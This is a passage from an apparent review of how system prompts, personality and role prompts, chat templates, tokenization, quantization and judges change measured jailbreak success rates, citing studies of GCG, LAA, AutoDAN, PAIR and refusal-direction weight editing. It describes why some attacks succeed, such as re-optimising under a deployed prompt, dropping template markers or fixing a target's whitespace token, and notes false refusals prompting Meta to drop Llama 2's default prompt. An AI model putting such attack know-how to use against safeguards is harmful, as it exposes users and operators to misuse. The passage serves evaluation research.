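In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) avoided this selection problem by editing the weights of several models to suppress refusals instead of searching for prompts. They then sent each edited model 159 HarmBench requests, with and without its default system prompt.

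| Edited model | With default system prompt | Without system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% |

With the defaults in place, Llama 2 7B looks far safer than Qwen 7B. Without them, the two models are about equally vulnerable.

Llama 2's default system prompt contains safety instructions and Qwen's doesn't, but this cannot fully explain the difference between the models. When Arditi and colleagues gave Llama 2's default prompt to the Qwen models, the success rate fell only from 79.2% to 75.5% on the 7B model and from 84.3% to 78.0% on the 14B model. They also tried 12 system prompts, ten of which mention safety or ethics, on both 7B models. The success rate averaged 30.0% on Llama 2 (standard deviation 23.3 points) and 76.7% on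 Qwen (standard deviation 5.9 points). They suggest that Llama 2 may respond more strongly to system-level instructions in general.

These models had edited weights, and intact models might respond differently. But the same safety instructions can also have a large effect on one intact model and almost none on another, as the results for GPT-3.5 and Vicuna show.

### Why Meta removed the default

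Meta stopped recommending this default in August 2023, weeks after it released Llama 2. *System Prompt Update*, a note in the company's Llama 2 code repository, attributes the change to user reports of false refusals, in which the model refused questions it should have answered. It mentions overly broad instructions to be cautious as a possible cause. Meta kept the prompt as an example for people who wanted to experiment with it.

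"Llama 2 with its default system prompt" is therefore ambiguous. Beyer and colleagues follow the later advice and test Llama 2 without a system prompt, while Arditi and colleagues use the original default, as HarmBench's rules require. The edited 7B model's attack success rate is 79.9% without the system prompt and 22.6% with it.

Meta's advice for Llama 4 uses system prompts for the opposite purpose. *Suggested System Prompt* recommends a good system prompt to reduce false refusals and "preachy" language, and reproduces a template that presents the model as a companionable conversationalist. A prompt that reduces refusals of harmless requests might also reduce refusals of harmful ones, but the advice includes no jailbreak results.

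The relevant system prompt also depends on the attacker's access. Arditi and colleagues point out that the default system prompt is a sensible choice for testing a system that attackers can only query. An attacker who has the weights can leave it out.

### When removing the system prompt lowers success

On Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, a system message raised attack success. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on 100 HarmBench requests, and it succeeded on 77% with a system message and 47% without one. The 95% intervals, roughly 68% to 85% and 37% to 57%, do not overlap, so the choice of requests is unlikely to explain the difference. Changing the chat template, the token filter or the numerical precision in the same experiment had a smaller effect in each case.

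The system message's content could explain part of the reversal. Meta's example message for Llama 3.1 contains dates and an instruction to be a helpful assistant, but no safety rules. Removing it might therefore reduce compliance, whereas removing Llama 2's default takes away a reason to refuse. The evidence from other models is mixed. *Is the System Message Really Important for Jailbreaks in Large Language Models?* also took the prompts found with the long message and retested them with a short, neutral message and with no message. On Llama 2 13B Chat, 97.0% succeeded with the short message and 67.7% with none, which fits this explanation. On the 7B model, the two rates were almost equal, and on GPT-3.5 the prompts succeeded slightly more often with no message (91.0% against 83.6%).

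Omitting the system message may also change jailbreak success if developers trained the model mostly on conversations that open with one. The input would then be unusual for the model, which might refuse more often or follow the attack's text less reliably.

A third possibility is that the missing system message made GCG's search harder. Beyer and colleagues ran the attack from scratch in each configuration and counted a request as a success if the prompt from any of the 250 search steps worked. Without a system message, the compliant opening that GCG aims for may start out less probable. The search could then end before it finds a working prompt, even if the model is no more likely to refuse a finished jailbreak.

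Replaying finished prompts would help separate these explanations. A tester would search for jailbreak prompts once with the system message and once without it, then test both sets with and without the message. If both sets did worse without the message, the model's response to finished prompts must have changed. If each set did best in the format it was found in, the prompts had adapted to that format. Beyer and colleagues report only the two cases in which the search and the test used the same format.

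### Personality prompts

An operator's system prompt often has nothing to do with safety. Park and colleagues tested whether such prompts still affect jailbreaks, using seven open-weight models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, three attacks (PAIR, LAA and AutoDAN) and 50 requests from AdvBench. They built each attack text with no added system prompt, then replayed it at temperature 0 with each of five system prompts describing one of the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism).

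Without an attack, none of the requests succeeded under any prompt. The table gives the success rates under LAA, in percent.

| Model | None added | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2 | 14 | 58 | 16 | 10 | 44 |
| Llama 2 13B | 14 | 38 | 14 | 18 | 6 | 22 |
| Llama 3 8B | 88 | 84 | 76 | 80 | 72 | 72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90 | 82 | 86 | 38 | 52 | 72 |
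| Qwen2.5 7B | 92 | 96 | 90 | 94 | 96 | 92 |
| Mistral 7B | 98 | 100 | 92 | 96 | 98 | 98 |
| Vicuna 7B | 96 | 98 | 94 | 96 | 96 | 96 |

The largest rise was on Llama 2 7B, from 2% to 58% with the conscientiousness prompt. The largest fall was on Llama 3.1 under AutoDAN, from 54% to 2% with the agreeableness prompt.

Across all three attacks, at least one personality prompt raised the success rate in 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack. The study compares one default with the best of five alternatives, so even if all six conditions were interchangeable, some personality prompt would still beat the default in about 17 or 18 combinations. In nine of the 18 cases, the rise was only one or two requests.

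On average, the personality prompts made almost no difference. The mean success rate over the 21 combinations was 37.8% with no added prompt and 38.2% with a personality prompt. The study is good evidence that an ordinary system prompt can greatly change the result for a particular model and attack, but not that such prompts generally make models less safe.

It is also hard to predict a prompt's effect from its meaning. The conscientiousness prompt describes a cautious person who considers the consequences of their actions, yet it produced the largest rise in success rate. On Llama 2 13B, the same prompt left LAA's success rate unchanged. Park and colleagues conclude that no trait is inherently safe or unsafe.

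Greedy decoding may explain why one system prompt can have such a large effect. After the LAA attack, refusal led by an estimated 1.5 units on a typical request to Llama 2 7B, so a system prompt that shifted the scores by 2 units would reverse the outcome. The same shift would not change the outcome of a request without an attack if refusal led by 10 units. The 0% success rate without an attack therefore does not show that the personality prompts left the model's refusals equally firm.

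### Whether the effect holds on other requests

The rise on Llama 2 7B also appeared in a larger test of 520 AdvBench requests, where LAA's success rate was 1.5% with no added prompt, 53.9% with the conscientiousness prompt and 48.3% with the neuroticism prompt. The effect varied by topic. Among malicious software requests, 12% failed under all six conditions, compared with 67% of terrorist content requests, although there were only 12 requests for terrorist content.

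Llama 2 7B's high sensitivity on AdvBench did not carry over to two other sets of requests, MaliciousInstruct and JailbreakBench, where the jailbreak success rate stayed at 0% under all six conditions. The judge for these sets only looked for refusal phrases, a method that usually counts too many successes, so the choice of judge does not easily explain the zeros.

Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 show the same problem. On AdvBench, the two models look almost equally vulnerable to LAA by default, with attack success rates of 88% and 90%, but with the extraversion prompt their rates differ by 42 points. The table compares this result with the other two sets.

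| Requests | Llama 3, none added | Llama 3, extraversion | Llama 3.1, none added | Llama 3.1, extraversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 88% | 80% | 90% | 38% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 84% | 53% | 97% | 69% |
| JailbreakBench | 58% | 31% | 90% | 60% |

With the extraversion prompt, Llama 3.1 is safer than Llama 3 on AdvBench but less safe on the other two sets. GPT-4 scored only the AdvBench responses in this table, but the gap on AdvBench is similar with the refusal-phrase judge (92% for Llama 3 and 44% for Llama 3.1). The reversal therefore probably comes from the requests or from how well the attack worked on them.

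### Everyday roles and changes of wording

To test more typical prompts, Park and colleagues randomly chose 15 role prompts from a public, user-contributed collection. All begin with "Act as" and are about as long as the personality prompts. On Llama 2 13B, LAA succeeded 14% of the time with no added prompt, and the role prompts changed that rate by −10 to +50 percentage points. On Llama 2 7B, all 15 raised the success rate.

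| Role | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 2% | 14% |
| Philosophy tutor | 24% | 64% |
| Creative writing coach | 86% | 48% |
| Executive assistant | 10% | 38% |
| Data analyst | 74% | 12% |
| Frontend developer | 68% | 6% |
| Performance engineer | 20% | 4% |

The philosophy tutor prompt's encouragement of open-ended ethical discussion may not explain its effect on the 13B model, because the same prompt was one of the less harmful roles on the 7B model. The data analyst prompt raised success there to 74%, and all five personality prompts had also raised LAA's success on that model. LAA's 2% success on the 7B model with no added prompt may therefore be the unusual result, partly because the attack texts came from a search that had mostly failed under that condition.

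Park and colleagues also tested whether the personality prompts' exact wording matters. They had GPT-4o paraphrase each prompt and kept ten paraphrases per trait that stayed close to the original in meaning and length. They then replayed LAA on Llama 2 13B with each paraphrase.

| Trait | Original prompt | Mean of ten paraphrases | Range of paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 38% | 46.8% | 40–56% |
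| Neuroticism | 22% | 36.8% | 24–46% |
| Extraversion | 18% | 34.8% | 26–48% |
| Conscientiousness | 14% | 20.0% | 12–30% |
| Agreeableness | 6% | 18.4% | 8–32% |

The traits kept the same order, and the choice of trait accounted for 73.5% of the variance among the paraphrases, so the prompt's meaning clearly matters for this model and attack. The wording matters too, since the success rate for agreeableness varied between 8% and 32%. For four of the five traits, the original prompt gave a lower rate than all its paraphrases. That is very unlikely to be chance, so something about GPT-4o's rewriting seems to have made the attack more successful. A tester who used a paraphrase instead of the original could easily get a rate 10 or 20 points higher.

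### Measuring sensitivity to the system prompt

Park and colleagues propose a number that summarises how much the success rate changes across system prompts. Their State Sensitivity Indicator (SSI) for a model m and an attack a is

SSI(m, a) = 1 − 2 · Std(ASR(m, a, s))

where Std is the standard deviation of the success rate over the six conditions s, with each rate written as a number between 0 and 1. The standard deviation of such numbers cannot exceed 0.5, so the indicator runs from 0 to 1. A value of 1 means that the success rate is the same under every prompt.

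Larsen's Safety Stability Index has the same abbreviation but measures how consistent the verdicts on a single request are. A model that answered identically every time under each system prompt would score 1 on Larsen's index, even if its jailbreak success rate varied widely across Park and colleagues' six conditions.

For Llama 3.1 under LAA, the six rates have a standard deviation of 0.189, which gives an indicator of 0.621, compared with 0.881 for Llama 3. But the two models score almost the same on the other two sets of requests (0.804 and 0.808 on MaliciousInstruct, 0.780 and 0.782 on JailbreakBench). The indicator therefore describes a combination of model, attack and requests, not the model alone.

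A low value also doesn't show whether the system prompts made the model more or less safe. Llama 2 7B scores 0.600 on AdvBench because every personality prompt raised LAA's success rate, while Llama 3.1 scores almost the same because every one lowered it. High values can be just as misleading. Vicuna reaches 0.977 under LAA only because the attack succeeds at least 94% of the time under every prompt. Park and colleagues recommend using the indicator alongside the success rate.

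### What changes inside the model

Park and colleagues also looked for the system prompt's effect on Llama 2 13B's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes its input. They recorded the activations just before the reply began, for 50 requests under six conditions, and trained a simple classifier to predict from these activations whether the LAA attack would succeed. The classifier defines a direction in activation space, and each input has a position along that direction.

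The predictions scored up to 0.976 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The average position for each system prompt had a correlation of 0.94 with that prompt's success rate. This correlation is weaker evidence than it appears because it rests on at most six points, and the classifier was trained on the successes and failures that make up those rates. The same 50 requests recur under all six conditions, so the classifier may also have learned which requests are easy.

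Prompts that played no part in the training are a better test of the direction. For the 15 everyday roles, the prediction score was 0.890 and the correlation with the success rate was 0.61, so the direction generalizes, though with much less precision.

Park and colleagues only measured positions along this direction, and they do not claim that it causes the change in success. A different internal change could affect both the position and the reply. Arditi and colleagues have causal evidence for a related direction. In 13 chat models, suppressing it reduced refusals of harmful requests, and strengthening it made the models refuse harmless ones. But they found their direction by a different method and did not test whether personality prompts act through it.

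### Replaying an old attack or building a new one

A system prompt may block existing jailbreaks without making new ones harder to find. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan, 2024) showed this with a simple rule that an output is unsafe if it contains the word "purple". A program can check this without error, so a judge's mistakes cannot affect the result.

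In one study, researchers added a system prompt that told the model never to output a particular word, then replayed GCG attack texts they had optimised without that prompt. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the system prompt stopped 86.3% of the attacks. When they ran the optimisation again with the system prompt in place, it stopped only 0.7%. The measured attack success rate for the same defence could therefore be 13.7% or 99.3%, depending on whether the attacker adapts to it.

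On the other two models, Vicuna and an instruction-tuned version of the first Llama, the system prompt stopped less than 3% of even the old attacks. This fits the earlier evidence that Llama 2's chat models respond unusually strongly to system prompts.

Old attack texts are a reasonable test of the risk from people who copy jailbreaks found under another system prompt. To estimate the risk from an attacker who can test against the deployed system, evaluators have to run the attack search under the deployed system prompt. The attacker may not need to know what that prompt says, because a black-box search can adapt to the model's responses.

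The distinction between blocking known jailbreak prompts and withstanding a new search also applies to attempts to improve system prompts. *Is the System Message Really Important for Jailbreaks in Large Language Models?* describes using a language model to rewrite the long safety message over 30 rounds, keeping the versions that blocked the most prompts. On Llama 2 13B Chat, the best versions blocked all 700 test prompts. But these prompts had all been found under earlier conditions, before the new messages existed. The paper's own search had found 300 prompts that succeeded against the original safety message, so a new search might well succeed against its replacements.

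Rebuilding an attack for a new system prompt doesn't always make it more successful. When Park and colleagues reran LAA's search under each personality prompt, the success rates changed by no more than 12 points on any model, and the largest change was a decrease. By the refusal-phrase judge, the rate on Llama 3.1 with the extraversion prompt stayed at 44%, compared with 94% with no added prompt.

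This is probably because the new search produced exactly the same optimised text as before in about 80% of cases. Park and colleagues limit their conclusion to LAA with its default parameters. A search that adapted more closely to the extraversion prompt might raise the 44%, just as re-optimisation overcame the ban on "purple".

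## Chat templates, tokenization and numerical precision

The format of a conversation can affect whether a model refuses, even if the wording of the request and system prompt stays the same. Refusal training uses conversations that all follow one chat template. If the template's markers are replaced or removed, the input is unlike most of that training data, and the model may not refuse as it was trained to.

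The chat template can also affect a related behaviour, how often models say they are just an AI. In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) asked eight open-weight chat models about themselves. Using the same weights, they said this in 53% of responses with the template and 36% without it. The base models, which had no chat training, did so in 12%. Removing the template also moved the chat models' internal activations part of the way back towards those of the base models.

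### Refusals without the template

Omitting a model's instruction markers can also weaken its refusals. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, sent 400 direct harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat in several formats. GPT-4 rated each response from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only a 5 counted as a success. With a short introductory text before the request, the success rate was 16.25% without the markers and 4.75% with them. With a minimal format, it was 11.75% without markers and 2.75% with them.

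The effect depends on how firmly the model refuses. On AdvBench, at most one of 520 requests succeeded in any format. The other 400 requests came from categories where fine-tuned models tended to fail, so the model probably favored refusal less strongly on them.

Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) removed parts of the template separately in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*. The table gives success rates for plain HarmBench requests. Boundary tokens mark where the sequence begins and where turns end.

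| Model | Full template | No boundary tokens | No role labels | Request alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12.2% | 16.4% | 22.3% | 35.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 11.6% | 15.7% | 17.8% | 14.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 17.7% | 32.4% | 48.8% | 32.1% |

Every change to the chat template raised the compliance rate, but removing part of the template can raise it more than removing all of it. Qwen complied most often when only the role labels were missing.

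Some of these increases may not reflect real compliance. An appendix to *ASCII Attack* (2026) compares 320 responses with the template and 320 without it. Without the template, the share of degenerate text rose from 0.3% to 76.9%. Measured attack success fell from 25.6% to 13.4% according to one judge, but rose from 1.6% to 19.7% according to another, Llama Guard 3. Most of the responses judged successful without the template were degenerate text, so the paper draws no conclusion about the template's effect on attack success. Lyu and colleagues' results are less likely to have this problem, because nonsense is unlikely to get GPT-4's highest harmfulness rating.

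A tester may not know which template is in use. In the *ASCII Attack* tests, the program that ran the model added a template automatically, but a query for the stored template returned only a placeholder that passes the prompt through unchanged.

### Where the model processes the request

A model reads from left to right, so the template tokens after the user's message can collect information about the whole request. *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* (Leong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether refusals depend on these tokens, using six chat models and pairs of harmful and harmless requests with the same number of tokens.

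They first examined the models' attention heads, the components that determine how much each earlier token contributes at a given position. Attention tended to shift from the request to the template when the request was harmful. In one head of Llama 3 8B, for example, it moved from the word "tea" in the request to the role label "assistant".

They then ran the model on each harmful request, replacing some of its internal values with those from the harmless request. Replacing values at the template's positions moved the model strongly towards compliance, even when they changed only a few attention heads. Replacing them at the request's own positions had much less effect in most models.

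This is causal evidence that the models use information stored at the template's positions. However, Leong and colleagues measured compliance in this experiment with a score calculated from the model's activations, not by reading replies. The template was also present throughout, so the experiment does not show what determines compliance without one.

The model's reply starts directly after the chat template's final tokens. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) reports that Llama 2 7B Chat began 96.1% of its replies to one set of harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Changing the template therefore changes the text immediately before the tokens that usually determine whether the model refuses or complies.

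### Fine-tuning in one format

Further training can weaken refusals more in one format than in another. Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on school mathematics problems in several formats, then tested each version on the 400 harmful requests. The three formats in the table all include the instruction markers. Rates for the fine-tuned versions are averages over three training runs.

| Format in fine-tuning | Tested with markers only | Tested with introductory text | Tested with safety prompt |
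|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 2.75% | 4.75% | Below 1% |
| Markers only | 11.00% | 20.50% | 1.08% |
| Introductory text | 8.08% | 46.42% | 1.00% |
| Safety prompt | 6.83% | 18.92% | 18.08% |

In each test format, the version fine-tuned in that format is the least safe. Testing the last version with only the plain markers would give a success rate of 6.83%, compared with 18.08% in its own training format.

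Budathoki and colleagues found a similar dependence when they trained small models to imitate larger ones on harmless instructions. They trained one version of each model with the chat template and one without it, and tested three models on two benchmarks. When the test prompts used the template, the version trained with it was less safe in all six comparisons. On the SORRY-Bench requests, the success rate against Gemma was 16.0% before training, 19.2% after training without the template and 51.4% after training with it.

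When the test omitted the template, the results were mixed. The version trained with the template was clearly less safe in three comparisons, the other version was clearly less safe in two, and the two were practically tied in one. Testing in a single format can therefore miss much of the damage from further training.

### Small changes to a working setup

The differences so far come from missing markers or further training. In the GCG experiment on Llama 3.1 8B that tested the system message, Beyer and colleagues also tested smaller changes that a careful researcher might make without noticing. The first row is their reference setup, and each other row changes one part of it.

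| Setup | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Meta's template, strict token filter, 16-bit weights | 77% |
| Hugging Face's default template | 85% |
| Token filter from nanoGCG | 78% |
| Token filter that allows non-ASCII characters | 73% |
| 8-bit weights | 71% |

Meta recommends one chat template for the model, but Hugging Face's library supplies a different one by default. A researcher who calls the library's standard function could reasonably assume that it produces the recommended format.

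**Token filter.** GCG changes tokens directly, but a user sends text, and some token sequences can never result from tokenizing text. Suppose the attack text ends in "sun", the next part of the prompt begins with "flower", and the vocabulary has a single token for "sunflower". The tokenizer would merge the two, so the model would receive a different sequence from the one GCG tested. The filter in nanoGCG, a widely used version of the attack, converts the attack tokens to text and back to see whether they change. It misses merges with the surrounding prompt, which the strict filter catches. Another setting determines whether the search may use non-ASCII characters, such as accented letters or Chinese characters.

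**Numerical precision.** The weights of a model with 8 billion parameters take up about 16 gigabytes when stored at 16 bits each. Storing them at 8 bits cuts that roughly in half and may be the only way to fit the model on a smaller graphics card.

With 100 requests, chance could explain each of these differences from the reference setup. If two setups were equally vulnerable, a gap of at least 8 points, like the one between the templates, would appear about 15% of the time, and a gap of at least 6 points, like the one for 8-bit weights, about a third of the time. Chance could also explain the 14-point gap between the highest and lowest rates, because it is the largest of ten gaps between pairs of setups. If all five setups were equally vulnerable, at least one gap that large would appear more than 10% of the time.

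Results for each request could settle whether chance explains the difference, because every setup used the same 100 requests. If Hugging Face's template added eight successes and lost none, chance would be an unlikely explanation. If it added 14 and lost six, the net gain would still be eight, but chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 12% of the time.

Beyer and colleagues conclude that minor details can significantly affect the outcome, but in this experiment only removing the system message had an effect clearly beyond chance. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation problems, cites a study in which subtle changes to the prompt format moved Llama 2 13B's accuracy on ordinary tasks by up to 76 points. It treats a similar effect on safety tests only as a concern to investigate. That caution fits the evidence on small differences between working templates, but Lyu and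 colleagues had already measured a clear effect of missing markers on refusals.

### What 8-bit weights change

Quantization stores each weight as one of a limited number of values, 256 for 8 bits. If the values are 0.01 apart, for example, a weight of 0.1234 becomes 0.12. This changes the model the same way in every run, unlike the rounding differences caused by batching, so repeating the test will not reveal it.

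The paper by Beyer and colleagues reports a 14% reduction from 8-bit weights, but this compares 71% with Meta's template to 85% with Hugging Face's. With Meta's template in both cases, the reduction is 6 points.

By contrast, *MOMAT* (2026), which proposes a defence for quantized models, cites earlier work in which aggressive quantization weakened refusals. *MOMAT* attributes this to rounding errors that make it harder for the model to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

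The two findings are compatible. The 6-point reduction could be chance, and 8-bit weights are a fairly mild form of quantization. Rounding the weights might also weaken refusals while making GCG's search less effective, since GCG uses the weights to choose which changes to try. Plain requests would then succeed more often on the quantized model, and GCG less often. Running the same finished prompts at both precisions would separate the effect on refusals from the effect on the search.

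### One invisible token

A mistake in the attack's target text had a much larger effect. Llama 2 begins each reply with a whitespace token before the first word, so the compliant opening that GCG optimizes for must include that token. The tokenizer doesn't add it automatically, even with the correct template.

Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on Llama 2 7B Chat with and without this token in the target, using the first 100 HarmBench requests and no system prompt. After 250 steps, the attack had succeeded on 91% of requests with the token and 63% without it. The 95% intervals, roughly 84% to 96% and 53% to 72%, do not overlap, so chance does not plausibly explain the difference.

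Without the token, the search has to make the model start with a word where it would normally produce whitespace. If the whitespace token has 99.9% of the probability there, the target's first word can have at most 0.1%, even if the model is certain to comply. Much of the search then goes toward displacing the whitespace instead of overcoming the refusal.

The error is easy to miss because nothing crashes, and the software often removes whitespace tokens when it converts the reply to text. Beyer and colleagues therefore advise developers to compare the target with the model's actual replies token by token.

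The model was equally vulnerable in both runs, but the faulty attack made it look safer. If a team tested a new defence with the faulty program and compared the result with another laboratory's 91% success rate on the undefended model, the defence would appear to reduce attack success by 28 percentage points even if it did nothing.

The target's wording may create a similar problem. Nearly all of HarmBench's targets begin with "Sure, here". Beyer and colleagues gave a range of models a harmless request for a blog post about a software library and measured how likely each was to begin its reply with those words. The likelihood varied widely, and was extremely low for many models with extra safety training. Such a model may resist an attack that aims for "Sure, here" but be more vulnerable to one that aims for an opening it would naturally use.

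### Prompts that users cannot send

Other errors in the attack program can make a model look less safe than it is. Chat services normally add the special tokens for roles and turns themselves and treat user input as ordinary text. An attack prompt that contains a real end-of-turn token may work when researchers feed tokens directly to the model, but ordinary users of such a service cannot send that token. Counting the attack as a success therefore overstates the risk from those users.

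Beyer and colleagues call a token sequence admissible if it can result from text that a user submits. They found that the widely used attack programs in nanoGCG and HarmBench often fail to exclude special tokens and other impossible sequences. On Llama 3.1, attacks succeeded 78% of the time with nanoGCG's filter and 77% with a strict one, so the first filter's gaps had little effect there. Both setups used a filter, so the comparison does not show how much the rate would rise without one.

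The chat template also affects what a user can send. *Know When To Fold 'Em* (2026) lists the formats of five popular models, including DeepSeek 7B Chat, which marks roles with the plain words "User" and "Assistant". Anyone can type these words, so they are admissible. Someone who has a model's weights can give it any token sequence, so in that case even prompts with real special tokens are a risk.

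### Deliberate changes to a template

Someone who redistributes a model could also alter its template on purpose. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) treats templates as a possible attack route because they rank above the user's input in the model's instruction hierarchy. Accidentally testing with the wrong template causes a measurement error if the deployed model uses the correct one. But if the deployed model uses the altered template, a test with that template measures its behaviour correctly, and a test with the original could miss a change in refusals.

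Templates can also serve as a safeguard. The same paper compares models with a safety-oriented system prompt, a safety-oriented template, both or neither. Using both raised the refusal rate for malicious prompts by an average of 12.5% compared with using neither, and none of the models refused any prompt in a harmless test set. The paper recommends controlling who writes templates and where they come from, since restricting what templates can do would break legitimate uses. Two copies of a model with identical weights can therefore have different jailbreak success rates if their template files differ.

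## Can published success rates be compared?

Two tests of the same attack on the same model can give very different success rates. GCG succeeded on 91% of 100 requests to Llama 2 7B Chat when Beyer and colleagues ran it, but on only 4.2% of 520 requests in *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026). Both figures can be correct because the teams measured success differently. Beyer and colleagues counted a request as a success if the prompt from any of 250 search steps worked, according to an automatic judge. Wan and colleagues labelled one response per request by hand. The requests also came from different benchmarks, and the two teams may have run the search differently. If the papers had tested attacks with different names, a reader could easily have attributed the 87-point gap to the attacks.

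The argument that published rates cannot be compared has four premises:

1. The success rate depends on the settings.
2. Papers use different settings or do not report them.
3. The effects of settings are as large as the differences that papers claim.
4. Readers cannot correct for the settings afterwards.

Some settings affect measured success more than others. Changing the system prompt raised one attack's success rate from 2% to 58%, while most changes of temperature barely moved the single-attempt rate on Llama 2 13B Chat. A difference in settings between two papers may therefore have little effect on their results, but a reader can rarely tell in advance.

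### What a comparison claims

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion depends on what a comparison is meant to establish. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a new jailbreak that succeeds on 65% of requests and an older one that succeeds on 40%. The new jailbreak succeeds more often on the test, but the claim that it works better also covers requests and responses that nobody tested.

Comparing jailbreak success rates is like comparing survival rates in a clinical trial. If 65% of patients survive for three years on a new treatment and 40% on the standard one, doctors who call the new treatment superior are generalising from these patients to all similar patients. The measured survival rates only estimate the underlying probabilities in that population (the estimands). The doctors also assume that three-year survival is a good measure of superiority, although side effects and cost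 might matter too.

Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together make a comparison meaningful:

- **Conceptual coherence** means that the estimands are worth comparing. If the trial compared two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the standard one, no number of patients would make the comparison fair. Comparing the best of 392 responses with a single response has the same fault.
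- **Measurement validity** means that each measured rate is an accurate estimate of its estimand. A judge that makes many errors can violate this condition even if the estimands match.

To define what a jailbreak test is meant to estimate, a researcher has to specify what counts as success, which kinds of harmful request are of interest, and the conditions under which the attacker works, which include most settings.

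Using the same procedure twice does not guarantee a valid comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a developer that includes a benchmark in the training data of its next model. The benchmark is unchanged, but it no longer measures the same thing in both models.

Scoring two models with the same judge can cause a similar problem. The reanalysis of o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet by Beyer and colleagues also covered 313 harmful requests. According to an automatic judge, o1 responded safely to 87.5% and Claude to 78.9%, a gap that chance would produce less than 1% of the time if the models were equally safe. In a human check, the figures were 92% and 90%, a gap that chance could easily explain. The judge had underestimated Claude's safety by about 11 points and o1's by about 4.5.

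Changing the judge can reverse which of two models has the higher jailbreak success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues cite results from the paper that introduced LAA, in which a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a language model as the judge, the rates were 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

A valid comparison can use different procedures for different models. For example, a researcher measuring toxic speech in Canada needs one definition of toxicity but separate tests for English and French. Similarly, sending Llama's chat template markers to a Qwen model would make the procedure identical for both models, but it would test Qwen in a format that hardly anyone uses with it.

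Different settings therefore don't by themselves rule out comparing two published success rates. Two papers with different output limits or judges could still estimate the same quantity if each procedure measures it accurately, but readers would need evidence that it does.

### What papers use and report

Mazeika and colleagues surveyed earlier work for HarmBench in 2024 and found at least nine evaluation setups in ten papers. PAIR shared a setup with TAP, a related attack that searches a tree of prompts, and AutoDAN shared one of its two setups with GCG. The count is now old, and its setups include the requests and the judge as well as the settings.

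The LAA, AutoDAN and PAIR papers used different temperatures (1, 0.7 and 0), which makes their success rates hard to compare. When Park and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B at temperature 0, AutoDAN succeeded on 16% of requests and LAA on 2%. Comparing AutoDAN's 16% with LAA's 20% at temperature 1 would make LAA look slightly better, even though it did far worse when both were tested at temperature 0.

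There is less evidence on how often papers omit their settings. Beyer and colleagues write that details such as chat templates and quantization are "often not clearly communicated", and Monteuuis and colleagues write that most papers neither fix nor report the tested model's temperature. Neither team gives a count. Monteuuis and colleagues also say that the omission makes results incomparable, which contradicts their later advice that papers need not report this temperature.

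Wan and colleagues reviewed definitions of harm in 76 red-teaming papers found in a June 2025 search. Of these papers, 66 reported attack success rates.

| Source of the definition of harm | Papers |
|---|---|
| Developed for the paper | 5 |
| Adopted from earlier work | 23 |
| Left to the judge model | 18 |
| No definition given | 23 |

Some papers fit more than one row, and others fit none. The review covers self-described red-teaming work in major conferences and journals, so it may miss many jailbreak studies. The review is good evidence that papers often leave the success criterion unstated. For temperature, system prompts and templates, the evidence consists of individual cases and the impressions of researchers in the field.

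Attempts to reproduce attacks provide indirect evidence. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) compares the success rates of rebuilt attacks with those in the original papers. For the six attacks with the largest shortfalls, the rebuilt versions scored 16.2 points lower on average, and a second round of corrections reduced the shortfall to 7.6 points. These averages overstate the typical shortfall because they cover only the worst cases. The paper attributes much of the shortfall to implicit defaults, such as how the program structures prompts and when it retries. The corrections did not help one attack, ISA, and its remaining gap probably comes from details such as message formatting and the default output limit.

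### How large the effects are

Typical effects of settings are smaller than the ones that get the most attention. Park and colleagues' main tests covered seven models, three attacks and five personality prompts, which allows 105 comparisons between a personality prompt and no added system prompt. The median change in the success rate was 4 percentage points, or two of the 50 requests. The change was at least 10 points in 24 comparisons, and 38 or more in five of those. All five involved Llama 2 7B or Llama 3.1. On Vicuna, no personality prompt changed any rate by more than 10 points.

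In this sample, an ordinary system prompt created a difference of ten points or more about a quarter of the time. Two papers usually differ in several settings at once, and the effects may add up or cancel out. There is therefore a convincing case that settings matter as much as a claimed advantage of ten points. The case is weaker for an advantage of 50 points, because few single settings can produce a difference that large. A different counting rule easily can, however. When Nguyen and colleagues sampled 100 responses to each request at temperature 0.8 without any attack, the success rate was 100% under a judge that looks for refusal phrases and 50% under a stricter judge.

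Chance alone can also produce a ten-point difference. If two papers each test 100 different requests and measure rates near 50%, the difference has a 95% margin of error of about 14 points. With 500 requests each, the margin shrinks to about 6 points, so chance no longer explains a ten-point gap, though different settings still might.

### Whether readers can correct for the differences

Some corrections are simple if the paper contains the right data. The formula for judge errors, for example, can be solved for the real probability of success:

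α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

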